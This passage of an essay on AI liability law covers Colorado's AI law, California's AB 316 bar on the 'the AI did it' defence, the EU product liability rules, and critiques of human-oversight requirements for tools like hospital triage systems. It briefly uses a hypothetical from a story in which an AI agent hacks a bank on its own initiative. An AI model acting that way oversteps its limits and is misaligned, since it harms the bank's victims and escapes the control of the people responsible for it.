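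Colorado's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it may change little at first. Only the state attorney general can enforce the right to review, and a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission has also suggested that federal law may override Colorado's, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

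### California and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not assume that a human was watching the system.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its main example is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

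Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* addresses this by letting defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault.

This compromise leaves much of Matthias's responsibility gap open. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee. Suppose an AI agent hacks a bank on its own initiative, as in Carro and Lagnado's story. Its developer can't escape liability in California just by saying that the agent chose to do it. But if a victim sues for negligence, the developer can still argue that it tested the agent carefully and that nobody could have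 foreseen the hacking. This argument would probably fail for the developer in the story, which had not tested its system adequately.

The law therefore rules out an excuse that is weaker than it sounds, without making anyone pay for harm they could not have prevented. That seems reasonable, though it will disappoint victims of accidents that no one could have foreseen.

### Dividing fault in Colorado

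Colorado's law also covers discrimination lawsuits. If the loan applicant shows that the bank's decision was discriminatory and that the AI system materially influenced it, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the bank (the deployer) and how much to the system's developer. The developer is liable only if the bank used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

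Here the law treats the two companies as sharing control. The developer controls the design and the instructions, while the bank controls how it uses the system. The companies can't undo this division by contract, because the law voids terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts.

Nguyen and colleagues found that when mock jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, they sometimes moved its share to the victim. Colorado's law creates no new way to assign fault to the applicant. But it doesn't specify which company is responsible for the AI's contribution, so blame could still shift from one company to the other.

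### Liability without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive depends least on whether anyone controlled the machine at the moment of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes injury. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The family of a patient who died would have to prove that a triage tool was defective and that the defect caused the death. If the tool's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either point if the family shows that it is likely. A nurse's failure to catch the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family, though the nurse can still be at fault under other laws.

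Control still plays some role in this law. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they result from something it still controls, such as software updates. It can usually avoid liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. So the directive is stricter than a negligence rule, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will always pay.

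### Can oversight requirements do harm?

The strongest critics of oversight laws think these laws can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. For example, if a court uses a poor tool to predict which defendants will reoffend, officials can defend it by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The judge then becomes responsible for errors she may have no good way to detect.

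Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on human oversight, and to show evidence that the oversight works. Under this proposal, the public would then be able to review that justification. This puts the burden on the institution that chose the algorithm instead of on the employee who has to work with it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require human involvement without deciding what the person should do. The person might be there to correct errors, explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong. These jobs need different conditions. A nurse who has to correct a triage tool needs time and the patient's chart, but someone who only has to take the blame needs neither. If the law doesn't specify the job, a hospital can comply by employing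 someone who does little more than take responsibility for the tool's errors.

The public may accept this arrangement too readily. In the triage experiments, laypeople held a nurse about equally responsible whether she approved every ranking or only monitored the tool. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

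*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a narrower criticism. The Act asks developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions of its use. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a nurse attended a training course but can't easily show that she was unaware of a bias when she approved a particular ranking.

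Defenders of oversight can reply that these arguments apply only to bad oversight. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the requirement that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively", so a stop button that overseers have no time to press should not be enough. Giving overseers more time, better training and real authority could also fix many of the failures critics describe.

This reply is more convincing for Colorado's loan applicant than for the nurse. A reviewer who reconsiders one refusal can read the original documents, and the applicant can point out what the system got wrong. The nurse has to notice rare errors in a constant stream of rankings, which is close to the monitoring that the NTSB says humans do very badly. More time would help her, but thorough checking would defeat much of the tool's purpose, as Matthias pointed out. A review after the decision isn't a substitute either,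 because the patient may have died by then.

Regulators could settle some of this disagreement by testing overseers with planted errors, as the driving simulator study did. If trained staff with enough time still miss most of the errors, the critics are right about that system, and the law should not count the staff as a safeguard.

### Should the law follow public opinion?

The main argument for following public opinion is that rules can lose legitimacy if they seem arbitrary to ordinary people. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* adds that research on public views can make AI regulation more democratic. These arguments are persuasive for questions about values. The public has a right to be heard on whether a machine should help decide on parole, and on whether a developer or a user should bear more of the cost of an accident.

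Whether a nurse could have recognised a wrong ranking in three seconds is a question of fact, and most people could be wrong about it. If the law treated her nominal authority as real control because most people do, it would punish her for something she couldn't prevent. It would also give hospitals a reason to appoint more overseers like her, since each would take blame that might otherwise fall on the board.

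Correcting public opinion also has a drawback, because a family that hears the nurse was not at fault may feel that nobody is answering for the death. But laypeople already hold the hospital's IT staff and board somewhat more responsible when a triage tool is badly designed. A court could therefore excuse the nurse and hold the hospital responsible for giving her an impossible job, without asking the public to accept an unfamiliar idea.

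To do this fairly, a court would have to consider the nurse's fault only after establishing how much time, information and training she had, instead of leaving jurors to infer her control from her job title.
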